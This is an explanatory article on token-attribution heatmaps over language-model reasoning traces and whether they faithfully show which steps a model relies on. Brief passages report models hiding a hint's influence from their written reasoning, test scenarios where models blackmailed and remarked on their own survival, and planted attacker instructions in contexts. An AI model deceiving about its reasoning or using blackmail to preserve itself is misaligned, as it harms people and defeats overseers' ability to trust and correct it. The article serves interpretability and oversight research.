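# Scoring reasoning steps by token attribution: do the heatmaps show what a language model relies on?

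## What a heatmap over a reasoning trace shows, and what "relies on" means

Token attribution is a family of methods for explaining what a language model writes. Each method scores the tokens (words or pieces of words) in a text the model has processed by their importance to a chosen output. Many of these methods come from work on classifiers, which take one input and return one label. Researchers now also apply them to the reasoning that a language model writes before it answers. They combine the token scores into one score per sentence and draw the results as a heatmap, with darker colour for higher scores.

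A heatmap like this looks like a diagram of how the model reached its answer. To check whether it is one, we first need to define what it means for the model to rely on a sentence.

### How a language model writes

A language model writes one token at a time. At each position, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the tokens so far, then picks one and adds it to the text. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) describes each prediction as a small classification problem whose input keeps growing because it includes the model's own earlier output.

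In *State over Tokens*, Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) describe a person solving a problem on a whiteboard, with a memory that resets every ten seconds. In each interval, the person can read the board and add one word. They lose anything they worked out but did not write down, and have to work it out again from the board. A language model is in much the same position between one token and the next.

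A reasoning trace (or chain of thought) is the text a model writes before its final answer. Traces can be long, so people work with steps, usually sentences, instead of single tokens. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) analysed 20 traces, which averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens.

Within one round, information moves from earlier tokens to later ones through a mechanism called attention, which *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) made the core of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The model holds three vectors for each token: a query, a key and a value. To update position $i$, it compares that position's query with the key of every token $j$ up to that point and converts the comparisons into weights:

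$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_k})}$$

Here $d_k$ is the number of entries in each key vector, and $a_{ij}$ is the attention weight from token $i$ to token $j$. The model multiplies each value vector by its attention weight and adds up the results. Each attention head does one such calculation, and each layer of a model runs many heads side by side. The model in *Thought Anchors* has 48 layers of 40 heads, so any two tokens have 1,920 attention weights between them.

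There are at least two reasons for caution in reading these weights as importance scores. First, a head's weights are never negative and always sum to one, so, as *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) points out, the head cannot lower them all at once, even where no earlier token deserves much attention. Second, a weight gives only the proportion in which a value vector enters the sum. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) notes that this leaves out the vector's size, so a large weight on a tiny vector may have little effect. The obvious way to score tokens is to average the weights over all heads and layers, which *AttnTrace* (2025) uses as its baseline, but *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) describes such naive averages as unreliable.

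### A small example

Take a prompt of three sentences:

- P1: A baker fills 4 trays with rolls.
- P2: Each tray holds 12 rolls.
- P3: The baker sells 30 rolls; how many are left?

The model writes four steps and then the answer, 18:

- S1: First find the total number of rolls, then subtract the ones sold.
- S2: 4 × 12 = 48.
- S3: 48 − 30 = 18.
- S4: Check: 18 + 30 = 48, which matches.

A heatmap of this text is a grid. Each row is something the model wrote, each column is something that came before it, and the colour of each cell shows a score. The scores below are invented, and each row sums to one, as in many real maps.

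| | P1 | P2 | P3 | S1 | S2 | S3 | S4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 | | | | |
| S2 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.00 | 0.30 | | | |
| S3 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.50 | | |
| S4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.40 | |
| Answer | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.25 |

The upper right is empty because a token can only draw on tokens before it. The rest of the grid mixes three links that are worth keeping apart. The cells under P1 to P3 in the first four rows are links from prompt to step: the multiplication in S2 draws on the two sentences that supply its numbers. The triangle under S1 to S4 holds the links from step to later step. The bottom row, under the same four columns, holds the links from step to answer. (Three cells remain at the bottom left, for whatever the answer takes straight from the prompt without going through the reasoning. They become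 important below.)

Evidence about one link is not evidence about another. P1 scores zero in the bottom row, and someone who looked only at that row would wrongly conclude that the number of trays is irrelevant to the answer. It affects the answer through S2 and S3. Methods also differ in which cells they fill. According to Walker and Ewetz, earlier methods for explaining generated text kept only the prompt columns. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) introduces AttriCoT, which scores every earlier unit against every later one, whether the units are prompt sentences, steps or parts of the answer.

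### What it means to rely on a step

Each cell in the heatmap holds a score calculated by a formula, and that score alone doesn't show whether the model relies on a step. To test whether it does, we have to change the step and see what happens. Here, a model relies on a token or step if changing it in a stated way would change the model's output. The type of change has to be stated because deleting a sentence, replacing it with another and blocking attention to it can give different results.

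In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) give a strict definition of what it means for a later step to rely on an earlier one. They remove the earlier step, keep everything else up to the later step, and have the model write the later step again with randomness switched off. If the new sentence differs in meaning from the old one, the later step depended on the removed step. They leave out pairs of neighbouring steps because, when the last sentence of a text is deleted, the model simply writes it again.

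Their definition holds the text in between fixed, and this choice matters a great deal. The general distinction is older than language models. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, illustrates it with a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, and the aspirin may itself affect the disease. The total effect of the drug is the difference it makes when patients go on taking aspirin as they normally would. The direct effect is the difference it makes with aspirin intake held at some set level. Write $Y$ for the outcome, $x$ and $x^*$ for treatment and no treatment, and $z$ for the fixed level of aspirin:

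$$\text{total} = P(Y_x = y) - P(Y_{x^*} = y), \qquad \text{direct} = P(Y_{xz} = y) - P(Y_{x^*z} = y)$$

In the baker problem, the plan S1 is the drug, the steps after it are the aspirin, and the answer is the outcome. Suppose we delete S1, leave S2 to S4 exactly as they stand, and ask the model how probable "18" is now. It was 99% before and it is 99% still, since "48 − 30 = 18" is sitting there in the text. The direct effect of the plan on the answer is nil. Now suppose we delete S1 and everything after it, and let the model write on from the prompt a hundred times, throwing out the runs in which it restates the same plan. Some runs still multiply first. Others count in trays: 30 rolls are 2.5 trays, so 1.5 trays remain. Say the half trays cause enough slips that only 80 of the hundred runs end in 18, against 95 with the plan in place. The total effect is then 15 percentage points, for the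 same sentence and the same answer. The plan adds nothing once the calculation exists, but it had a lot to do with which calculation came to exist. (These figures are invented too.)

The first procedure is a fixed-text test, which changes an earlier part of the trace and rescores the later text as already written. The second is resampling, which generates new continuations. Wei and colleagues choose the first for AttriCoT, partly because they want to explain the particular trace that a user sees and partly because it takes less compute. Rescoring takes one pass through the model for each change, whereas Bogdan and colleagues generated 100 continuations at each sentence.

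The direct effect of a step depends on what one holds fixed. Pearl describes a patient for whom the drug works only together with aspirin, so it has no direct effect when aspirin is held at zero but has one when aspirin is held higher. Likewise, S1 might directly affect the answer if the text between them were muddled instead of correct. The total effect can make a step look unimportant merely because the model tends to restore it after it is deleted. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) found that ideas deleted from a trace often reappear a few sentences later.

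The direct effect is relevant to where the digits of the answer came from, while the total effect is relevant to which sentence determined the direction of the reasoning. A score computed over a finished text, with every later step already in place, looks like a possible measure of direct effects. Even if that score were perfect, a pale cell under S1 would not show that the plan didn't matter.

### Looking right and being right

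*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes between an explanation's plausibility, or whether it convinces people, and its faithfulness, or whether it accurately reflects how the model arrived at its output. An explanation can have either without the other, and the paper argues that a plausible but unfaithful one may be the worst case.

The table above is plausible because it shows S2 drawing on the sentences with the 4 and the 12, and S3 drawing on S2. But anyone who can do the sum could have coloured it in roughly this way without running a model, so its plausibility proves nothing about the model. This table was in fact made without running one.

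Some evidence suggests that people are poor judges of which reasoning steps depend on which. In an experiment by Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 80 people with at least a bachelor's degree read traces for simple school arithmetic problems. For each of 50 marked steps, they had to pick which of four earlier steps changed it when removed. They were right 29% of the time, while guessing would give 25%. In one question, the marked step was "Each sprint is 60 meters." One option restated the problem, including the 60 metres, but the correct choice was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." A heatmap that highlighted the restatement would have looked sensible but been wrong by this test.

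The test is demanding, though, because it counts any change of meaning in the next sentence, including changes that would never affect the answer. With the "Hmm" sentence removed, the model's next sentence began "So first, maybe I should find", which suggests a change in the order of the work more than in the arithmetic. The result is therefore evidence that readers cannot predict what the model will write next. It is weaker evidence about whether they can spot the steps that matter to the answer, though appearances mislead there too. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) describes two nearly identical self-checks in one trace. One had no effect, while the other raised the chance of the final answer from about 52% to 94%.

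For a heatmap, then, faithfulness has to mean that the scores agree with the effects of interventions. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, add a second condition: the scores must predict the effects of a stated set of changes, and those changes must be of a kind that the model's training prepared it for. In the baker problem, for example, deleting S2 leaves "48 − 30" with no source for the 48, which is text the model would hardly ever write. Its response may reflect how it handles unusual text more than what S2 contributed.

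### Whether the reasoning is honest, and whether the map is right

The word "faithful" is also used in a different debate, about whether the written reasoning accurately describes how the model got its answer. People often confuse this with whether the heatmap is faithful, but either can be faithful without the other.

Suppose the prompt has a fourth sentence, "A professor thinks the answer is 20," and the model relies on it but writes a plausible trace that ends in 20 and never mentions the professor. The trace is a dishonest account. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 result that reasoning models mentioned using such hints less than 20% of the time. A heatmap of the same trace could still be accurate. It would reveal the professor's influence through a dark cell linking that sentence to the answer, or to the steps where the reasoning turns toward 20.

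Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, put the honesty question in terms of routes. Information can travel from the prompt through the reasoning to the answer, or take a shortcut from prompt to answer (the three cells at the bottom left of the table). They ask three things of a faithful trace:

- Sufficiency: the trace settles the answer, so that little uncertainty remains once one has read it.
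- Completeness: given the trace, the prompt adds almost no further information about the answer.
- Necessity: changing the trace changes the answer.

The baker's trace is sufficient, since anyone who reads S1 to S3 knows the answer is 18. It may not be necessary, because a strong model could get 18 from the prompt alone and write the steps without using them. Reading the trace can't settle this, so one has to alter the steps.

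Something like decoration seems to occur in practice. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) describes medical reasoning that looks genuine, but where removing any single step changed the answer less than 2% of the time across 486 questions. That alone doesn't make the reasoning useless, since steps can back each other up, and the paper has a separate category for traces that improve accuracy a lot even though the individual steps are interchangeable. An accurate heatmap of such a trace should show every link from step to answer as pale. But a method that divides a fixed total among the steps, as attention does among tokens, will make some step dark whether or not any of them affected the answer.

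Conversely, text can have a large influence without being an honest account. *State over Tokens* imagines a program that computes a number sequence but adds ten to every intermediate value it writes down and subtracts ten when it reads the value back. Each written number is essential to the result, so a correct heatmap would mark all of them as important, even though each is false if taken at face value.

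### What people want the maps for

When a model gets a long problem wrong, a heatmap might help an engineer find the sentence where the reasoning went wrong. A misleading map would have the engineer fix a sentence that didn't contribute to the error. *Thought Anchors* includes a similar grid for a question about how many binary digits a certain base-16 number has. It links the sentence where the model starts to recheck its first answer of 20 to the later one where it notices a conflict with 19, and then to the explanation that leading zeros don't count. That grid comes from blocking attention to each sentence in turn, so it records the effects of interventions and not merely scores.

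Attribution scores are also used to check sources. *AttnTrace* looks for the passages in a long context that led to an output, including instructions or false documents planted by an attacker. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use their scores to remove the less important parts of a context before a model answers from it, which improves its answers. If the scores are wrong, a planted document can stay in the context, or the passage with the evidence can be removed.

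The stakes are higher in oversight. Jia and colleagues observe that a reasoning trace helps people monitor a model only if it reflects the computation behind the answer. A trustworthy heatmap could show an overseer which sentences to take seriously. An untrustworthy one could leave the sentence that mattered pale, so that nobody looks at it, or highlight a sentence that merely sounds alarming. In test scenarios where models resorted to blackmail, some traces contained remarks about the model's own survival, which a worried reader would focus on. When Macar and colleagues resampled those traces without such remarks, the decision to blackmail hardly changed.

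## How token scores are computed and pooled into step scores

The colours in a heatmap of steps usually depend on which attribution method scores the tokens and which pooling rule turns a step's token scores into one number. (Some methods skip the token scores and remove whole steps.) Several methods and pooling rules are available, and different choices can give the darkest colour to different steps.

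Most of the methods start from what the model would output if only part of the text were present. $N$ is the set of pieces of text under study, which can be tokens or steps, and $v(S)$ is the output when only the pieces in the subset $S$ are present. In the baker problem, the output could be the probability of the answer "18".

### Leave-one-out

The simplest method removes one piece and records how far the output falls:

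$$\text{score}_i = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$$

Each removal requires one forward pass (one run of the model over the text). For a trace of average length in *Thought Anchors*, removing every token in turn takes about 4,200 passes, and removing every sentence takes 144. One pass gives the probability of every token after the gap, so removing S1 once fills the whole column under S1 in the heatmap. Wei and colleagues use this in AttriCoT. By default, they run one pass per unit of prompt or output, then fit a linear regression that predicts each later unit's log probability from which earlier units were present. With single removals and no penalty term, the regression returns the drops in the formula above. In a variant that needs more passes, they also remove random pairs, so the regression can average over several removals of the same unit.

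Leave-one-out scores can be misleading when the text repeats information. Suppose sentences A and B both state the result, and either is enough for the model to give the right answer. Then $v$ is 1 if at least one is present and 0 if neither is. Removing only one of them leaves $v$ at 1, so both score 0, even though removing both would reduce $v$ to 0.

This is common because reasoning traces are full of restatements and checks. Wang, Liu and Ren (2026), in *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces*, reject leave-one-out for a closely related reason: omitting a segment seldom changes the final prediction much while the text after it stays intact. Leave-one-out measures this direct effect, so the small change is a defect only if the score is meant to credit a step for what it led to.

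### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a group's winnings among its members. Imagine adding the pieces of text one at a time in a random order and crediting each piece with the change in output when it arrives. A piece's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

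The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the pieces in $S$ come before piece $i$. The two redundant sentences, A and B, have only two possible orders. In each order, the first sentence raises the output from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing. Each sentence therefore scores 1/2, and the scores add up to the full change.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that Shapley values are the only additive scores with three properties. The scores, plus a constant, sum to the model's output. An absent feature scores zero. If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever else is present, its score does not fall. Their method, SHAP, defines $v(S)$ as the model's expected output given the features in $S$, averaged over the values the missing features might have taken. That average is hard to compute,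 so they approximate it, for example by treating the features as independent of each other.

The exact formula can't be computed for a long trace, because 144 steps have $2^{144}$ subsets, or about $2 \times 10^{43}$. One can sample orders instead, but each order takes about one pass per piece. *AtMan* (2023) estimates that SHAP takes several hundred thousand passes, which makes it impractical for large language models. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, also warn that many of the subsets are unlike anything the model saw in training, and that its behaviour on them may distort the scores. A random third of the sentences in a proof is an example of such a subset.

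*TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024) estimates token scores for prompts with less computation. It removes each token once, adds a random sample of other token combinations, and has the model write a new response to each shortened prompt. It then measures how similar each response is to the original by comparing word counts, with common words weighted down (TF-IDF). A token's score is the average similarity when the token was in the prompt minus the average when it was not.

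This difference of averages omits the weights in the Shapley formula, so it estimates something slightly different. Suppose there are three sentences, and the output is 1 if at least one is present and 0 otherwise. Each sentence has a Shapley value of 1/3. Over all eight subsets, the average output is 1 with a given sentence and 3/4 without it, so the difference of averages is 1/4. Horovicz and Goldshmidt rescale the scores at the end, which removes the discrepancy in this symmetrical case but may not in others. They also tested the method without any extra random combinations. It follows algebraically that the ranking in that setting is exactly the leave-one-out ranking, with the same blind spot.

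TokenSHAP also measures a different output from the other methods here. The model writes a new response each time, so the scores reflect a total effect of the prompt on the response. But "18 rolls are left" and "20 rolls are left" share most of their words, so their measured similarity can be high even though the answers differ. In their main test, Horovicz and Goldshmidt inserted random words into prompts. The original words outscored the inserted ones by 0.033 on average, compared with 0.017 when scores were assigned at random. Random scores should produce no gap, so the test was noisy, and the method's margin over chance was small.

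### Gradients

A gradient measures how fast the output changes as one nudges an input. Words can't be nudged, but a language model first converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers, and those can. Gradient times input multiplies each number in a token's embedding by the gradient with respect to it and adds up the products:

$$\text{score}_t = \sum_k x_{tk}\,\frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial x_{tk}}$$

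Here $F$ is the output and $x_{tk}$ is the $k$-th number in the embedding of token $t$. Scoring every token for one output takes one forward pass and one backward pass (the calculation that produces gradients), which is the least computation of any method whose scores depend on the output.

A gradient measures only the effect of small changes to an input, so it can miss the input's overall effect. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2, the gradient is zero, so the input gets no credit, even though changing it to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. A model's output may be similarly flat when the model is already sure of its answer.

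Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a path. It starts from a reference input $x'$, which stands for the absence of the text, and moves in a straight line to the real input:

$$\text{IG}_t = \sum_k (x_{tk} - x'_{tk}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_{tk}}\, d\alpha$$

The scores of all tokens sum to $F(x) - F(x')$, the difference between the output with the text and the output with the reference. In practice, one approximates the integral with a sum over points on the path. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were enough to come within 5% of the integral, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system. They recommend checking that the scores add up to the difference and using more points if they don't.

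Gradient methods require a smooth version of the redundancy case. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the degree to which each sentence is present, from 0 to 1, and let the output be $1 - (1-x_1)(1-x_2)$. When both sentences are fully present, the gradient with respect to $x_1$ is $1 - x_2 = 0$, and likewise for $x_2$, so gradient times input gives both sentences a score of 0, as leave-one-out does. Integrated gradients averages the gradient as both sentences fade in together, with $x_1 = x_2 = \alpha$. Each gradient is then $1 - \alpha$, which averages to 1/2, so each sentence scores 1/2, as it does with Shapley.

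Integrated gradients and Shapley values do not agree in general. Take the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$, which returns the smaller of two inputs. At $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 3$, with a reference of zero, integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, while Shapley splits it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result. They had also argued that integrated gradients was the only method of its kind with certain desirable properties. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) note in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that others found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they give four new sets of conditions under which the method is unique.

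Integrated gradients captures only part of a step's indirect influence on the answer, although Wang and colleagues use it to score the link from step to answer because, they argue, it captures both direct and indirect influence. The method computes gradients at a series of blends between a reference input and the finished text, increasing the weight of all the text together. A plan can therefore get credit at points where the later calculation has little weight, which leave-one-out would never give it. But the model never writes a different calculation, so the method cannot measure how the trace would have gone without the plan. Shapley values over a finished trace have the same limit. Both methods measure something between the direct effect with all the other text intact and the total effect that resampling measures.

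### A linear surrogate

Another approach is to remove many random combinations and fit a simple formula to the results. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, do this for the link from a provided context to a statement in the response. They keep or drop each context sentence with equal chance, compute the probability $p_i$ of the original statement for each shortened context, and find the weights $w_j$ that minimise

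$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i} - b - \sum_j w_j z_{ij}\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_j |w_j|$$

where $z_{ij}$ is 1 if removal $i$ kept sentence $j$ and 0 if it did not. The weight $w_j$ becomes the sentence's score. The last term, known as a LASSO penalty, pushes most weights to zero. That is what makes the method cheap: if only a few sentences matter, a few removals are enough to find them. In one example, 32 removals sufficed for a context of 98 sentences, where leave-one-out would need 98.

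SHAP has a close relative of this method. Lundberg and Lee proved that one can get Shapley values from a linear regression on subsets, without any penalty, if each subset of size $m$ out of $M$ pieces has the weight

$$\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{m}\, m\,(M-m)}$$

With four sentences, a text that keeps one or three of them has a weight of 1/4, and a text that keeps two has a weight of 1/8. So the Shapley regression gives more weight to nearly empty and nearly complete texts, while ContextCite mostly uses texts with about half the sentences missing.

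Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on news stories and encyclopedia articles, where a sentence often makes sense without its neighbours. They found that only a handful of sentences had much effect on a given statement. In a reasoning trace whose steps build on each other, more steps may matter, and the penalty would then set the scores of steps with small but real effects to zero. A random half of the steps would also read strangely.

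### Averaged attention and attention rollout

Attention weights take almost no extra computation, because the model already computes them as it writes. Fast implementations don't store them, however, so they may have to be recomputed. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that the plain average over heads and layers, summed over a sentence's tokens, came close to ContextCite for Llama-3-8B but did quite poorly for Phi-3-mini.

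In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang and colleagues replace the plain average across heads with a weighted one, learning one coefficient per head so that the weighted attention predicts the effect of removing text. Training takes about 64,000 forward passes and is done once per model. Scoring a new response then takes less than half the time of a single forward pass. They use the method to attribute responses to the context and, for a reasoning model, to its thoughts.

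An average over layers ignores the way the layers build on each other. After the first layer, the vector at each position already mixes information from several tokens, so attention to position 5 in layer 30 is not attention to token 5. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace the mixture back to the original tokens. A layer adds what it reads through attention to what the position already held, so they give each half the weight. With $W_\ell$ for the matrix of head-averaged attention weights in layer $\ell$ and $I$ for the identity matrix, which leaves every position unchanged,

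$$A_\ell = \tfrac{1}{2} W_\ell + \tfrac{1}{2} I, \qquad R = A_L A_{L-1} \cdots A_1$$

The entry $R_{ij}$ is the share of token $j$ in the final vector at position $i$, added up over every route through the layers.

Abnar and Zuidema tested this on a six-layer model that predicts whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They blanked out each word in turn and compared the effects with the attention scores. The rank correlation was 0.29 for raw attention in the last layer and 0.71 for rollout. On a sentiment classifier, however, rollout's correlation with gradient scores was only 0.13, compared with 0.09 for raw attention.

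*Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) cautions that rollout describes propagation through attention weights rather than exactly how the model's internal vectors change. *AtMan* points out that rollout also ignores the model's output probabilities, so the map for "18" at a given position would be the same as the map for "20".

### The same two sentences under each method

The table shows the scores for two sentences when either one suffices for the answer and when the answer requires both. The gradient rows use smooth approximations of these cases, and the surrogate row uses plain probabilities with no penalty. The compute figures are for scoring one output against 144 steps.

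| Method | Either suffices | Both needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 144 passes |
| Gradient times input | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 1 forward and 1 backward pass |
| Integrated gradients | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 | 20 to 300 forward and backward passes |
| Shapley value | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 | about 144 passes per sampled order |
| Linear surrogate | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 | 32 passes or more |
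| Averaged attention | not fixed | not fixed | close to none |

When either of two sentences is enough to produce the answer, leave-one-out gives neither any credit, and when both are needed, it credits each with the whole answer. Methods that average over many situations avoid both problems, but they give each sentence 1/2 in both cases, so a reader can't tell from the score whether deleting that sentence would destroy the answer or leave it unchanged. Attention has no fixed score in either case, because two models with identical outputs can spread their attention differently.

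### What counts as absent, and what counts as the output

All of these scores except the attention ones depend on what replaces the missing text. Wei and colleagues delete it, as do Cohen-Wang and colleagues, so all the later text moves up. In their later work on attention, Cohen-Wang and colleagues leave the tokens in place and block attention to them. Walker and Ewetz overwrite sentences with the end-of-text token and use its embedding as the reference input for integrated gradients. Wang and colleagues use the embedding of the padding token, a meaningless filler. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a set of course notes on attribution, also lists average embeddings and random text as options, and warns that the choice can change the scores dramatically.

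Sundararajan and colleagues recommend an all-zero embedding as the reference for text. No word has that embedding, but training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so zero is a natural limit. They also want the output at the reference to be near zero, so that the scores explain the output itself rather than its difference from an arbitrary level. This is hard to arrange for a reasoning trace. Suppose the model gives "18" a probability of 0.99 with the full trace and 0.60 when padding replaces the trace, because it can do the sum from the prompt alone. The scores of the trace then total 0.39. If padding replaces the prompt as well and the probability drops to 0.01, the scores total 0.98, and some of that belongs to the prompt. Both maps are valid, but they compare the full input with different references.

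The output needs a definition too. An answer or a step usually has several tokens, and the probability of the whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$\log P(y_1, \ldots, y_n) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \log P(y_j \mid \text{text so far}, y_1, \ldots, y_{j-1})$$

The "text so far" includes the earlier tokens of the step itself. If we delete S2 and rescore S3, "48 − 30 = 18", the model may give the 48 a lower probability, but once it has read "48 − 30 =" it can predict the 18 without S2. So most of the drop falls on one token. Wei and colleagues divide the sum by the number of tokens so that steps don't get larger scores just for being long. This can change which of two steps scores higher. For example, a drop of 2.0 on just one token of a six-token step gives a larger sum than a drop of 0.5 on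 each token of a two-token step (2.0 versus 1.0), but a smaller mean (0.33 versus 0.5).

The score also depends on the scale used to measure a change in probability. A rise from 50% to 90% is far larger than one from 99% to 99.9% in percentage points or log probability, but the two are nearly equal (2.2 and 2.3) on ContextCite's scale, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Bogdan and colleagues compare the model's entire probability distribution at each position in their attention-blocking grid, so a removal can change the score even if the token in the text stays as likely as before.

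Finally, one has to choose which answer to explain. Wang and colleagues score steps by their influence on the correct answer, even when the trace ends in a wrong one. Dark cells in their heatmaps mark where the trace moved toward or away from the correct answer. To find where a wrong answer came from, an engineer would need to score the steps by their influence on that wrong answer.

### Cutting a trace into steps

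Steps are most often sentences. Bogdan and colleagues argue that sentences are more coherent than tokens and less likely than paragraphs to combine several reasoning steps. Walker and Ewetz split the text at line breaks and then run a standard sentence splitter from NLTK, a language-processing library. *Tokengeist* (2026), which traces attributions through conversations with AI agents, uses a splitter from the same library. Splitting at blank lines instead gives paragraphs and avoids having to decide whether the full stop in "2.5 trays" ends a sentence.

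Wang and colleagues start a new segment wherever a blank line precedes a transition word like "Wait" or "Alternatively", since these words often mark a change of direction. The segments are longer, so a whole attempt at a solution can count as one unit. But a trace that never uses the listed words stays a single segment, however many ideas it contains.

How the text is divided into steps affects the step scores even when the token scores stay the same. Splitting one sentence into two steps divides its score between them, so a step that was the darkest on the heatmap may no longer stand out.

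### Pooling rules

Suppose now that we have a score $s_t$ for each of the $N$ tokens in a step, for a single output such as the answer. Step A has three tokens with scores of +0.6, −0.5 and +0.1. Step B has sixteen tokens, each with a score of +0.1. (Positive scores mean that a token raises the probability of the output, and negative scores that it lowers it.)

| Rule | Formula | Step A | Step B |
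|---|---|---|---|
| Signed sum | $\sum s_t$ | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| Absolute sum | $\sum \lvert s_t \rvert$ | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Signed mean | $\frac{1}{N}\sum s_t$ | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Mean absolute score | $\frac{1}{N}\sum \lvert s_t \rvert$ | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Square-root rule | $\frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}\sum \lvert s_t \rvert$ | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Direction consistency | $\lvert\sum s_t\rvert \,/\, \sum \lvert s_t \rvert$ | 0.17 | 1.00 |

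Step B ranks first under the absolute sum, by 1.6 to 1.2, but step A ranks first under the mean absolute score and the square-root rule. The model is the same in each case, and both maps would be labelled "integrated gradients".

The signed sum is the easiest to interpret. Integrated gradients and Shapley values divide a fixed total among the tokens, so the signed sum is the step's share of that total. If the tokens acted independently, it would also equal the drop in output from deleting the step, which would be 0.2 for A and 1.6 for B. In that case, the two rules that rank A first would be placing it above a step with eight times its effect.

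Wang and colleagues have a reason to use absolute values anyway. They observe that the first segments of a trace often have negative totals, even though these segments set up the problem and begin to explore it. They interpret some negative scores as wrong turns that the model had to take before it found the right one. On this view, a lot happened in step A, but the total hides it because the positive and negative scores nearly cancel. They may be right, but we cannot tell from the scores alone whether a wrong turn was useful or harmful, or whether the scores are just noise.

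Their main measure, attribution strength, is the square-root rule. They also measure direction consistency, the share of a step's total score that remains after positive and negative token scores cancel. They treat very high consistency as a sign of shallow text, such as a superfluous explanation of an answer already reached, and use both measures to choose segments for training. They would discard a step like Step B, which has a consistency of 1.00, even though it contributes more to the answer in the example.

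A heatmap of steps against steps needs one more kind of pooling, because both the row and the column now contain several tokens. Walker and Ewetz average over the whole block of token pairs. If $T_{ut}$ is the score of earlier token $t$ for later token $u$, and steps $i$ and $j$ have $N_i$ and $N_j$ tokens, then

$$\text{score}(i \to j) = \frac{1}{N_i N_j} \sum_{u \in j} \sum_{t \in i} T_{ut}$$

They then set negative cells to zero before linking the steps into an attribution graph. Bogdan and colleagues use the same block average on attention weights to look for heads that concentrate on particular sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues average over the later tokens but sum over the earlier ones, so their score measures the total attention a step receives rather than the attention per token. If attention were spread evenly over 100 tokens, a 40-token step would score 0.40 by their rule and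 a 5-token step would score 0.05, while the block average would give both steps 0.01.

One method in *Tokengeist* pools only the five highest attention scores in each segment, so that filler words don't dilute the scores of a few important words.

### A step as a single player

A step's Shapley value need not equal the sum of its tokens' Shapley values, because the two calculations compare different texts. When the whole step is one player, each text contains either all of the step or none of it, but when each token is a player, the average also includes texts that contain only part of the step.

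Let step X consist of tokens $a$ and $b$, and let step Y be the single token $c$. Suppose the output is 1 only when all three tokens are present. If the steps are treated as the players, X and Y score 1/2 each. If the tokens are the players instead, each scores 1/3, and X's total rises to 2/3 simply because it has more tokens than Y.

Now suppose that either complete step suffices. When the steps are the players, they again score 1/2 each. When the tokens are the players, $c$ gets the credit unless it arrives last, which happens in a third of the orders. So $c$ scores 2/3, and $a$ and $b$ score 1/6 each, or 1/3 in total. This time the longer step scores lower, because X needs both of its tokens to suffice, while Y needs only one.

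The two calculations agree when the effects of tokens in different steps add up. In most reasoning, steps depend on or duplicate each other, so the calculations can differ, and the choice between them depends on whether the question is about words or steps. If it is about steps, treating each step as a player fits the question better and avoids running the model on fragments like "4 = 48". Integrated gradients has no separate calculation for steps, because the score of a group of tokens is always the sum of their scores. For the smooth version of the first case (the product $abc$), it therefore gives X a score of 2/3 however the text is grouped.

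### Length and tokens that always draw attention

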